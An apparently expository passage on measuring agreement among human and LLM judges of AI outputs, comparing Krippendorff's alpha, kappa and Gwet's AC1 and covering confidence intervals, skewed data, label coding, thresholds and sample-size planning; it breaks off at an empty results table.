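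$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{11 \times (12.25 + 20.25)}{12 \times 12.25 + 20 \times 20.25 + 15 \times 64} = 0.76$$

For Cleo and Dan, the top of the fraction is 11 × 64 and the bottom is the same, so alpha is 0.53.

| Treatment of the answers | Ana and Ben | Cleo and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Ordinal | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| "Much" and "slight" merged into one answer | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Nominal alpha is higher for Cleo and Dan because they disagreed less often, while ordinal alpha is higher for Ana and Ben because they never disagreed by much. Merging the two kinds of win gives both pairs the same alpha. The merged version fits the data if a study will only count wins and ties, but a study that will report how large the wins were needs the ordinal version. Researchers should choose before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever version gives the highest alpha.

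*MedTutor* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system that writes teaching material from medical cases, merged answers in this way. Two radiologists rated the system's outputs from 1 to 5, and the researchers recoded the ratings to three points before taking squared differences. After recoding, a 4 and a 5 count as full agreement, and a 3 and a 4 count as one step apart. Alpha was 0.661 for one model's textbook summaries and 0.048 for multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that judges needed more detailed guidelines for the questions.

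The word "ordinal" doesn't always mean the same calculation. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) describes an R package whose ordinal option treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, which is Krippendorff's interval function. On a 12-item example from Krippendorff, his ordinal function gives 0.815 and his interval function gives 0.849. This small difference can move a study across a cut-off, so a report should name the function and the software.

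Hayes and Krippendorff give a larger example from research on news coverage. Five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed the challenger in a political race, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Not everyone rated every article, so there were 159 ratings out of a possible 200. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76. The nominal figure is low because about 37% of the entries in the coincidence matrix were mismatches. The ordinal figure is higher because 95% of those mismatches were between neighbouring points on the scale, which count as smaller disagreements in ordinal alpha.

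### How certain the figure is

A different set of 40 articles would have given a somewhat different alpha. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting a confidence interval with any agreement figure, because a single number looks more precise than it is. There is no simple general formula for how alpha varies from sample to sample, so researchers usually estimate this by *bootstrapping*. They draw new samples at random from the data they already have, calculate alpha for each, and see how widely the results spread.

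Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 95% confidence interval for alpha by resampling pairs of ratings. Their 40 articles provided 239 pairs in which two observers had rated the same article. A computer drew 239 pairs at random from these, with repeats allowed and with weights to account for how many observers had rated each article, and then calculated alpha. It repeated this process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81.

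The same 10,000 results show how likely alpha is to fall below a chosen minimum. About 95% of them were below 0.8, and about 1% were below 0.7. Hayes and Krippendorff interpret these percentages as probabilities about the true alpha, the value observers would reach if they rated every article of interest. On this interpretation, the true alpha is very unlikely to be as high as 0.8, even though the interval just includes that value.

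Krippendorff (2016), in *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation*, announced a revised procedure after one of Hayes's students noticed that the old one behaved oddly with very sparse data. The revision appears in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006), a note he updated in 2016. The revised procedure starts each resample with an alpha of 1, draws pairs at random, and subtracts the amount by which each mismatching pair reduces alpha. It still draws pairs rather than whole items, and it keeps *D*ₑ fixed at its value in the original data.

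### Problems with the bootstrap

Statisticians have found that this approach makes intervals too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies. When Zapf and colleagues tried Krippendorff's earlier procedure on simulated studies of 100 items, the intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time in the median case. Hughes tested the revised version in the *krippendorffsalpha* paper and reports 74%.

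One cause is that pairs from the same item aren't independent. When three judges split AAB, the judge who chose B produces two mismatches. Drawing pairs separately treats those mismatches as two pieces of evidence, so 100 items with three judges count as 300 independent observations. Zapf and colleagues instead drew whole items, each with all its judgements, and recalculated both *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ every time. In simulations with 50, 100 and 200 items, the resulting intervals contained the true alpha close to 95% of the time, and coverage was closest to 95% with 200 items.

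By the same logic, a study with several overlapping items per prompt, such as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, should draw whole prompts.

Keeping *D*ₑ fixed can also make the intervals too narrow. In *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes (2022) explains that alpha is a ratio of two estimates, so fixing one hides part of the uncertainty. His earlier R package resampled whole items but kept *D*ₑ fixed, and in 2021 he thought this performed well. In later simulations with 4 to 16 items, the intervals were often far too narrow. Recalculating *D*ₑ helped but wasn't enough, because a resample from so few items contains many duplicates and varies too little.

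For small studies, Hughes proposes a *jackknife*, which recalculates alpha with one item left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate alpha's uncertainty. He also replaces the usual estimate of alpha, which tends to be too low in small samples. The usual estimate was up to 10% too low with 16 items and four judges, and about 30% too low with 4 items and 16 judges, so adding judges is a poor substitute for adding items.

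On Krippendorff's 12-item example, the bootstrap from Hughes's package gives an interval of 0.46 to 1.00, and the jackknife gives 0.23 to 0.95. Both are too wide to be much use. Removing just one item, on which four people gave four different answers, raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. For the ten-item example above, resampling whole items and recalculating everything also gives a wide interval, from about 0.1 to 1, so an alpha of 0.60 from ten items is very weak evidence of how well the judges would agree on other items.

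The choice of method matters much less with plenty of data. Hughes compared the two on 1,937 air-pollution readings from seven monitors over 365 days and got intervals of 0.841 to 0.875 from the bootstrap and 0.835 to 0.880 from the jackknife. The CRAN page for the R package *krippendorffsalpha* recommends the customary method for larger datasets and Hughes's for smaller ones. For a typical comparison of AI outputs, with a hundred items or more, drawing whole items and recalculating *D*ₑ seems a sound choice. The interval of 0.71 to 0.81 for the newspaper articles came from drawing pairs and is probably too narrow.

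These methods resample items but keep the same judges, so they don't show how much alpha might change with different judges. A rough check is to recalculate alpha with each judge left out in turn. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), people graded AI outputs from 0 to 4, and alpha was 0.571 with an interval of 0.535 to 0.604. Leaving out any one person gave an alpha between 0.554 and 0.581, so no individual was responsible for the result.

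## Why alpha is used instead of percent agreement

If two judges each flip a coin for every item instead of reading the outputs, both will choose A on about a quarter of the items and both will choose B on another quarter, so their percent agreement will be about 50%. A reported agreement of 75% is therefore only halfway between coin flipping and perfect agreement.

Chance agreement also differs between studies, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures. It depends on the number of options, since two judges choosing at random among three options agree only a third of the time. It also depends on how evenly judges use the options. If judges give one answer 95% of the time and another 5%, two judges answering at random at those rates agree on 90.5% of items. Raw agreement of 90% is then slightly below chance,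 although it would be far above chance if the two answers were equally common.

### Converting raw agreement to alpha

When judges choose between A and B and use both equally often, a simple rule connects raw agreement with alpha. Pairing judgements at random gives mismatches half the time, so the expected disagreement is 1/2. The observed disagreement is 1 minus the raw agreement, *a*. In a large sample,

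$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1-a}{1/2} = 2a - 1$$

An alpha of 0.8 therefore requires 90% raw agreement, and the lower minimum of 0.667 that some researchers accept requires 83%. Alpha is slightly higher in small samples. With two judges and 20 items, 90% agreement gives an alpha of 0.805.

If one answer is more common than the other, random pairing produces more matches, so judges need higher raw agreement to reach the same alpha.

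| Share of judgements going to the more common answer | Raw agreement needed for alpha of 0.667 | Raw agreement needed for alpha of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 90% |
| 70% | 86% | 92% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 90% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 98% |

So in a large study with two possible answers, alpha can be at most 2*a* − 1. Raw agreement of 80%, for example, means that alpha is at most about 0.6.

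The rule fails when judges can declare ties, because randomly paired answers no longer mismatch half the time. If A, B and "tie" are equally common, two thirds of random pairs mismatch, and 87% raw agreement is enough for an alpha of 0.8. If nearly all answers are ties, the required agreement rises instead. PRIMEAPE's judges declared ties on 13.8% of pairs for overall quality and 94.6% for safety. If two judges declared ties at those rates and chose A and B equally often on the rest, an alpha of 0.8 would require 88% raw agreement on quality and 98% on safety.

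### Five criteria for a measure of reliability

Hayes and Krippendorff set out five criteria for a good measure, which go beyond correcting for chance, and compare several measures against them. The alternatives to alpha include Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for two judges, and Fleiss's kappa, which works for larger groups. A dash in the table means Hayes and Krippendorff give no explicit verdict.

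| Criterion | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss's kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for any number of judges and treats them as interchangeable | Two judges only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Depends on the answers judges used, not the number on offer | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Has meaningful values for perfect agreement and for none | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suits the type of answer (names, ranks or numbers) | Names only | Names only | Names only | Yes |
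| Has a known or computable sampling error | – | Approximately | – | Yes, by bootstrapping |

A measure called S, which assumes that chance spreads answers evenly over all the available options, shows why the second criterion matters. Two judges who agree on 85% of items when choosing between A and B have an S of 0.70. If the researchers add a tie button and neither judge presses it, S rises to 0.78 even though no answer has changed. Alpha does not change, because it uses only the answers that judges gave.

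Percent agreement fails the third criterion because only 100% has a clear meaning. A score of 0% requires judges to disagree on every item, which would hardly ever happen when they work separately, and the score expected from guessing depends on the number of options. An alpha of 0 always means that the answers have no statistical relationship to the items.

Alpha meets all of these criteria, which is unsurprising because Krippendorff helped write them. Some limitations of the other measures are easy to remove. Averaging over every pair of judges extends raw agreement to larger panels, and Artstein and Poesio describe versions of Cohen's kappa for several judges and for answers that differ by degree. Alpha's sampling error is harder to estimate than the table suggests, because the usual bootstrap intervals turned out to be too narrow. Alpha's practical advantage is that one formula covers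 missing judgements, panels of any size and ordered answers. When every judge chooses between A and B on every item, Fleiss's kappa is almost identical to alpha, so there is little reason to prefer one to the other.

### Cohen's kappa is a different measure

When two judges answer every item and the answers are unordered categories, alpha approaches an older measure, Scott's pi, as the number of items grows. James, in a guide to agreement measures, repeats the common mistake that alpha equals Cohen's kappa in this case. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, give the exact gap between alpha and pi as (1 − pi)/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of items. With 100 items and a pi of 0.60, alpha is 0.602.

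Pi and kappa use the same raw agreement but define chance agreement differently. For pi, it is how often two judges would match if each drew at random from both judges' combined answers. For kappa, each judge draws only from their own answers, so one judge's leaning towards A counts as part of chance.

For example, suppose two judges compare outputs A and B on 100 items. They both choose A on 25 and both choose B on 25. On another 45, the first judge chooses A and the second chooses B, and on the last 5 they do the reverse. Raw agreement is 50%. The first judge chooses A 70 times and the second 30 times, so together they choose each output equally often, and pi is 0. Alpha is 0.005. Kappa is higher, at 0.14, because the judges' opposite leanings reduce its chance agreement to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%.

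This is a defect in kappa as a test of reliability. Such a test should show whether other judges would produce the same data, and opposite leanings in two judges are evidence that they might not. Craggs and Wood argue that only measures that pool all judges' answers, such as pi and alpha, are suitable for reliability studies. Artstein and Poesio agree, but see a use for kappa in deciding how far to trust a verdict. When a judge who usually prefers long answers and one who usually prefers short ones choose the same output, their agreement is more convincing than that of two judges with the same taste.

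The difference is usually much smaller than in this example, because judges who agree often must also use the answers at similar rates. It shrinks further as panels grow. In a study with 18 people, Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a version that kept each person's answers separate, and the two values never differed beyond the third decimal place.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Researchers sometimes report the correlation between judges. Correlation measures whether two judges' ratings rise and fall together, so a constant gap between them doesn't affect it. If one judge rates three outputs 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is a perfect 1. Interval alpha, which uses squared differences, is 0, because the two ratings of the same output are as far apart on average as two ratings picked at random.

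*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows the effect in real data. Eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers gave 6,960 ratings of the emojis for 290 sentences, scoring each output from 1 to 5 rather than comparing outputs in pairs. The correlations between raters were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17, which Sadab and Sakhawat had first described as "low but positive agreement". Ordinal alpha was 0.014, with a confidence interval that included zero.

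The gap arose because the raters used the scale so differently, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. For one pair of raters, the correlation was 0.166 and alpha was −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

A constant gap between judges doesn't affect the ranking if every judge rates every system, because a generous judge raises all the scores equally. Researchers who only want a ranking could turn each judge's ratings into preferences and calculate alpha from those. That probably would not have helped the emoji study, because its raters also ranked the models differently. The correlations between their rankings were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00. The raters differed partly over length, since one gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji and another showed no clear preference for longer strings. Dropping one rater changed the winning model in two cases out of three. Sadab and Sakhawat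 estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would make it reliable.

### When one answer dominates

The main objection to alpha is that it can be close to zero when judges almost always agree. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters sort 125 people by whether they have a certain trait. Both say yes for 118 people and they disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.029 and alpha is −0.025. Because 97% of the answers are "yes", randomly paired answers would match 94.6% of the time.

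AI safety evaluations often have answers this lopsided. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges whether a model's response was a refusal, then repeated the question with the same response in other languages. On requests for advice in areas such as finance, where the model almost never refused, one judge's answers matched 99.89% of the time across six languages, but alpha was 0.00. On violent and other plainly harmful requests, where refusals were common, the same judge's answers matched less often, 95.97% of the time, but alpha was 0.91.

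*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about such results have grown since 2013. It also cites a comparison in which 20 measures gave significantly different results on the same data, so the choice of measure can determine whether a study looks reliable.

Alpha's defenders reply that the low values are correct, because only agreement on the rare answer shows that judges can tell items apart. Artstein and Poesio show that when one answer is rare, pi is roughly the probability that one judge gives that answer to an item if the other has. In Gwet's example, one rater said no twice and the other five times, but never about the same person. Both may have been right about most of the 118 people, but the data give no evidence that they could recognise someone without the trait.

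This makes a low alpha ambiguous. It may mean that judges disagree about the rare cases, or that there were too few rare cases to tell. Krippendorff's remedy is to collect a sample with enough variety. Artstein and Poesio report that he recommends each answer be common enough to produce at least five matches by chance. An answer that judges give 10% of the time produces about one chance match per 100 items, so meeting that standard would take about 500 items, and an answer given 5% of the time would need about 2,000. Feng and Zhao object that alpha can still be low when agreement is high, even in data that pass Krippendorff's own test for sufficient variety.

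### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed another measure, AC1, which stays high when judges nearly always match. It has the same general form as kappa, with a different estimate of chance agreement. If *p* is the share of judgements that go to one of two answers,

$$AC_1 = \frac{a - 2p(1-p)}{1 - 2p(1-p)}$$

Gwet reasons that judges agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a guess produces a match half the time. Nobody can observe how often judges guess, so he estimates it as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when both answers are equally common and 0 when everyone gives the same answer. Half of this, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is his estimate of chance agreement. For the 125 people in his example, AC1 is 0.94. *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) extends the formula to more than two answers and to missing judgements. AC2, the version PresenceBench used, gives partial credit for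 close answers.

AC1 equals 2*a* − 1 when both answers are equally common, so it matches alpha in large samples. The two coefficients diverge as the answers become uneven, because AC1's chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is what alpha uses as its expected *disagreement*. According to Feng and Zhao, Krippendorff objects that AC1 therefore corrects for chance only when expected agreement and expected disagreement happen to be equal.

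Feng and Zhao defend AC1 by arguing that people guess more when a task is hard, so chance agreement should rise with difficulty. In their data, AC1's estimate of chance agreement rose with difficulty, while alpha's fell. Hard tasks tend to spread answers more evenly, which lowers the agreement expected from pairing answers at random. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, also favoured AC2 over alpha after simulating studies with unevenly distributed answers.

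AC1's weakness is how it estimates guessing. Suppose two judges answer "safe" to 95% of items and "unsafe" to 5%, at random and without reading them. They agree 90.5% of the time. Alpha is 0, but AC1 is 0.90 because its estimate of guessing falls as the answers become more uneven, and here it is only 19% of items. A high AC1 on lopsided data can therefore come from careful judges or from judges who did no work. PresenceBench's figure of 0.959 for correctness has this problem, since nearly every answer scored close to 5 out of 5.

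Some researchers who evaluate AI systems have nevertheless moved to Gwet's measures. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges with human judges while testing tools at Bloomberg that search legal documents and write answers. They concluded that alpha can mislead when ratings are skewed, and recommended AC2 along with rank correlation measures. The table shows part of their comparison, in which people and models rated the relevance of search results from 1 to 4. The AC2 column uses squared differences.

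| LLM judge | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 40% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 30% | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

These results give little support to the claim that alpha is misleading. Alpha and AC2 rank the five models in the same order, and no independent standard shows which figure is closer to the truth. When Pradhan and colleagues calculated AC2 with plain rather than squared differences, it was lower than alpha for five of the six models they tested. They compared the measures only on search relevance, although the most skewed ratings they describe are of hallucinations. Their case rests mainly on the general argument about chance. The table also shows again that correlation is not agreement. Llama 2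 had the second-highest rank correlation but gave the same rating as people only 26% of the time.

### How labels change alpha in pairwise data

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute with pairwise comparisons because they choose which output to call A. They have no such choice when the question is whether a response is a refusal.

Suppose two judges compare systems X and Y on 200 items. Both choose X on 165 items, both choose Y on 5, and they disagree on 30. Raw agreement is 85%, and X receives 90% of all the judgements. If the researchers record each choice by the name of the system, the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, and

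$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.18} = 0.17$$

Alternatively, they can toss a coin for each item to decide whether X's output or Y's is called A, and use the same labels for both judges. The judges' choices are unchanged, but A and B now each receive about half of the judgements, so the expected disagreement is 0.5 and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.70.

| Labels | Agreement expected by random pairing | Alpha | AC1 |
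|---|---|---|---|
| System names | 82% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| A and B, shuffled for each item | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the labels are system names, chance agreement is the agreement expected from two judges who each choose X 90% of the time regardless of the item. Alpha then measures whether the judges agree about which items Y wins. They barely do, since when one judge chooses Y, the other also chooses Y 25% of the time, compared with 10% across all items. If the labels are shuffled, chance agreement is the agreement expected from two judges who pick an output without looking at either. Alpha then measures whether the judges pick the same output, so a shared preference for X's outputs counts as agreement.

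Shuffled labels are the better default for a blinded study. A judge who doesn't know which system wrote which output, and doesn't read the outputs, has no way of choosing system X 90% of the time. If judges favour X that strongly, they must be responding to something in the text. Shuffling also gives alpha and AC1 the same value, so the dispute over how to treat skewed data no longer affects the result.

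Alpha with system names is still useful when a study depends on individual verdicts, for example to find the prompts on which Y does better. It can also reveal that judges have a crude habit, such as usually choosing the longer output. If X always writes the longer output, this habit will make alpha high with shuffled labels, but alpha with system names may be close to zero.

Using system names as labels causes a different error when a study has more than two systems. Suppose four equally good systems meet each other equally often. Random pairing across the whole study mostly combines choices from different match-ups, so three quarters of the pairs mismatch, and raw agreement of 85% gives an alpha of 0.80. But a judge looking at one item chooses between only two outputs, so two judges flipping coins would match half the time. Their alpha should be 0, but this calculation gives 0.33. With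 shuffled labels, the two alphas are 0.70 and 0.

Whichever coding researchers choose, they must first convert "left" and "right" into choices of a specific output. Without this step, if each judge sees the outputs in a separate random order, alpha will be about 0 even if the judges always choose the same output. If two judges with 85% real agreement always saw the outputs in opposite orders, the unconverted labels would give an alpha of −0.70. An alpha near or below zero in a pairwise study is therefore a reason to check the labels before concluding that the judges disagree.

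### What to report

Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise reporting raw agreement alongside a measure that corrects for chance, and James adds that readers need to know how common each answer was. For pairwise data, researchers should also state whether the labels are system names or shuffled, and how they treat ties. When one system wins most of the time, it is worth reporting alpha for both kinds of label.

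Reporting the underlying counts takes little space and settles most questions about the choice of measure, because readers can calculate most of the measures themselves. With two judges and two systems, they need only how often both judges chose X, how often both chose Y, and how often they split. A reader given counts of 165, 5 and 30 can calculate raw agreement, AC1 and both versions of alpha. Cohen's kappa also requires knowing in how many of the 30 splits the first judge chose X.

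## Where the 0.8 threshold comes from and how studies set their own

If a study reports all of these counts and an alpha of 0.72, readers still have to decide whether 0.72 is high enough. Many researchers use a rule from Krippendorff.

| Alpha | What to do with the data |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | Rely on them |
| From 0.667 up to 0.8 | Draw only tentative conclusions |
| Below 0.667 | Discard them |

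Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes the 2004 edition of Krippendorff's textbook, which calls 0.8 customary and 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" when tentative conclusions are acceptable. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page from the text-analysis program's manual, cites the same limits from the 2019 edition. It also includes his advice to aim for an alpha of 1, if only as an ideal.

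### From a textbook remark to a rule

Krippendorff introduced alpha in the late 1960s. He was also working then on the methods of the Cultural Indicators Project with George Gerbner, his dean at Penn, according to the Annenberg School for Communication (2023). The thresholds researchers now cite go back to his 1980 textbook, *Content Analysis*.

Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) brought the 0.67 and 0.8 thresholds into computational linguistics. Researchers there were labelling conversations by hand and had no common way to show that the labels were reliable. One study measured how often seven people matched the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question, a figure that can't fall below 50%. Carletta proposed a version of kappa close enough to alpha that Krippendorff's remarks applied to both. She reported that content analysts generally considered values above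 0.8 good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 enough for tentative conclusions.

Carletta also repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on what researchers intend to do with the data. He wanted at least 0.7 because, when two variables both come from people's judgements and agreement on each is below that level, errors in the judgements often hide a relationship between them. For example, if both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.35. Carletta warned that dividing up a conversation may be inherently harder than sorting newspaper articles by subject.

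For the next decade, as Artstein and Poesio recount, computational linguists aimed for 0.8 or, failing that, 0.67. They treated the lower figure as an established boundary, although Krippendorff had described it in "highly tentative and cautious" terms. Some tasks met the higher standard. When people labelled what a speaker was doing in each utterance, such as making a statement or asking for information, agreement reached 0.83 with one set of 13 labels and 0.8 with another set of 42. It was harder to agree on which dictionary sense of a word a writer intended, and agreement in one large exercise averaged 0.58.

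Krippendorff became stricter, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". In a 2002 textbook, Kimberly Neuendorf compared several proposals and concluded that 0.9 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.8 would be acceptable in most situations, but that there was great disagreement about anything lower.

Artstein and Poesio concluded in 2008 that 0.8 is a good threshold if there has to be one. In their projects, only values above 0.8 had ensured labels of reasonable quality. But they doubted that one cut-off suits every purpose, since some useful collections of labelled conversation had reached only 0.7, and they did not want publication to depend on reaching a particular value. Reidsma and Carletta showed in simulations that agreement is also a poor guide to how well a model will learn from the labels.

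The case for 0.8 rests on custom and on experience with labelled texts. People who label texts usually follow a rulebook that defines each label, while judges choosing the better of two AI outputs often have only a one-sentence question, and the right answer may depend on taste. Even careful judges comparing outputs may not reach a threshold that is reasonable for labelling.

### The cost of a wrong conclusion

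Krippendorff argues that the minimum should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. For example, ATLAS.ti says that a result that could endanger someone's life calls for a stricter criterion. The customary 0.8 is a default for researchers who don't know the consequences.

A team choosing between two tones for a chatbot can switch back the next week if it chooses wrongly, so it might accept an alpha of 0.667. A hospital choosing a system to answer doctors' questions about drug doses has reason to ask for 0.9.

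### Why beating chance is not enough

Researchers often test whether agreement is significantly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff call this test irrelevant to reliability, because judges can easily do better than chance and still disagree too often for their judgements to be usable.

Suppose two judges compare 1,000 pairs of outputs and agree on 550. If both judges flipped coins, they would agree at least that often in fewer than one study in a thousand, so the result is highly significant. But alpha is only 0.10, and the judges disagree on 45% of the pairs. With enough pairs, almost any agreement above chance becomes significant. Carletta describes such a result as "reassuring, but no guarantee of reliability".

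Hayes and Krippendorff argue that the data should instead not differ significantly from perfect reliability. Taken literally, this standard is impossible to meet, since a single disagreement shows that reliability is not perfect, so they set a minimum and ask whether the true alpha reaches it. For their newspaper articles, the true alpha was very probably below 0.8, although agreement was far above chance.

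A low alpha can still reflect agreement above chance. Tossing a coin gives an alpha of 0, although ATLAS.ti remarks that accepting an alpha of 0.5 sounds "a bit like tossing a coin". When two answers are equally common, an alpha of 0.5 means 75% raw agreement. Judges who reach it are responding to something in the outputs, though a quarter of the pairs of judgements still conflict.

### Landis and Koch's labels

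In 1977, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a more lenient convention that gives each range of kappa a label. Artstein and Poesio describe it as the best-known convention in medical diagnosis. Researchers also apply it to alpha. The table compares it with Krippendorff's rule and shows raw agreement, calculated for two equally common answers.

| Alpha | Raw agreement | Landis and Koch's label | Krippendorff's rule |
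|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65% | Fair | Discard |
| 0.42 | 71% | Moderate | Discard |
| 0.65 | 82.5% | Substantial | Discard |
| 0.72 | 86% | Substantial | Tentative conclusions |
| 0.85 | 92.5% | Almost perfect | Rely on the data |

On Landis and Koch's scale, an alpha of 0.42 is "moderate" agreement, but Krippendorff would discard the data. Even "substantial" agreement can fall below his lower limit. Their labels describe how strong agreement is, while his rule determines what researchers may do with the data, so researchers can go wrong by treating a label as a pass mark. When judges choose between two outputs, "moderate" covers raw agreement from about 70% to 80%, compared with 50% from guessing.

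Researchers don't always apply the labels consistently either. The weighted kappas that the OpenEvidence study called moderate to high are only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

### A "commonly accepted" 0.60

Some studies cite a threshold that matches neither of Krippendorff's boundaries. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can stand in for people in social surveys. LLM judges scored the models' simulated interview answers. To check those scores, the researchers had three experts compare pairs of answers and say which they preferred overall. Alpha was 0.72 and Fleiss's kappa was 0.68. Lin and colleagues write that both exceed the "commonly accepted" threshold of 0.60, for which they cite no source, and call the agreement moderate but acceptable.

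The 0.60 minimum may come from Landis and Koch, whose "substantial" range begins at that value. It is lower than the 0.67 that Lin and colleagues require for alpha elsewhere in the same paper, for a separate task in which three researchers labelled 644 interview passages as positive, neutral or negative. For kappa, they require 0.60 on that task.

The expert comparisons passed under either threshold, because their alpha of 0.72 is also above 0.667. But under Krippendorff's rule, an alpha of 0.72 supports only tentative conclusions, whereas "acceptable" suggests that the matter is settled. The paper also gives no confidence interval for this alpha, so the true value could be below 0.667.

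It is less clear whether the interview labels meet the minimum. They had an alpha of 0.74 and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.67. With unordered labels and three answers for each of 644 passages, the two measures should match to three decimal places, so the alpha was presumably an ordinal or interval version. A nominal alpha would have been about 0.67, which is the minimum. A threshold therefore means little unless researchers also state which version of alpha has to meet it.

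### Setting a threshold in advance

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing their results can nearly always find one that they meet. They can also change the data until agreement is high enough. In one project that Artstein and Poesio describe, agreement on noun senses rose from about 0.45 to 0.86 after the researcher merged senses that people had confused. Merging similar answers can be sensible, but Artstein and Poesio note that doing it afterwards is not the same as running a study with fewer answer options from the start. A study's plan should therefore fix the answer options, the version of alpha and the treatment of ties, along with the minimum alpha.

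It should also fix how confident the researchers need to be that the true alpha exceeds the minimum. Krippendorff recommends a significance level of at least 0.05, which limits the risk of accepting unreliable data to 5%. This determines how many items the study needs. For two judges, he uses a formula from Daniel Bloch and Helena Kraemer:

$$N = 2z^2\left[\frac{(1+\alpha)(3-\alpha)}{4p(1-p)(1-\alpha)} - \alpha\right]$$

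Here α is the minimum, *p* is the share of judgements that go to a given answer, and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% risk. Suppose a company wants an alpha of at least 0.8 for a choice between outputs A and B, and shuffles the labels so that each receives half of the judgements. Then

$$N = 2 \times 1.645^2 \times \left[\frac{1.8 \times 2.2}{4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2} - 0.8\right] = 5.41 \times 19 \approx 103$$

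With four equally common answers, the formula gives 139 for a minimum alpha of 0.8 and 81 for 0.667. ATLAS.ti's manual lists the same figures. The number rises steeply when one answer is rare, as in a safety test where models seldom refuse.

| Minimum alpha | Two equally common answers | Two answers, one given 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 60 | 329 |
| 0.8 | 103 | 560 |
| 0.9 | 211 | 1,131 |

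ATLAS.ti calls these numbers "codings", which could mean items or individual judgements. The 2 in the formula is the number of judges, which suggests that codings are judgements. In that case, 103 codings from two judges would cover only about 52 items. Planning for 103 items is safer, as a direct calculation shows.

If the true alpha is exactly 0.8, two judges disagree on 10% of items on average. Over 103 items, they would disagree on five or fewer in slightly under 5% of studies. The company can therefore accept the data if its judges disagree on at most five items, which corresponds to a measured alpha of about 0.9. With 52 items, it could allow only one disagreement. A study that measures exactly 0.8 has not shown that the true alpha is at least 0.8, since the true value is about as likely to be lower as higher.

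Good judges can fail this test by bad luck. If their true alpha is 0.9, they have a 59% chance of passing with 103 items. With 200 items, the limit is 12 disagreements and their chance of passing is about 80%. At two minutes per judgement, the larger study takes about 13 hours of judging instead of seven. The extra time seems worthwhile because it cuts these judges' risk of failing from 41% to about 20%.

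These calculations assume two judges, independent items and evenly split answers. After collecting the data, researchers can compute a bootstrap interval and check whether its lower end is above the minimum. The plan should also state what they will do if it isn't, such as rewriting the instructions and recruiting new judges, or withholding a particular conclusion.

### A company that missed its own floor

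Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) followed such a plan in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*. They work for Redpine, a Swedish company, and were testing its product, which lets AI models search scientific papers. An AI agent answered 179 biomedical questions twice, once with ordinary web search and once with Redpine's search added. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked whether each answer stated the claims a good answer needed. By its count, the answers stated 80.1% of those claims with Redpine and 70.2% without it.

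The company wanted to know whether to trust the LLM judge's verdicts, so three experts labelled a sample of the answers it had judged, without knowing which search tools the agent had used. For each required claim, they recorded whether the answer stated it, contradicted it or did not address it. This task differs from choosing the better of two answers, but it raises the same question of reliability. Before the experts began, Dorm and Vesterbacka fixed the sample, the statistics and the minimum alphas required to call any LLM judge adequate.

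| Question for the experts | Minimum alpha | Alpha obtained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
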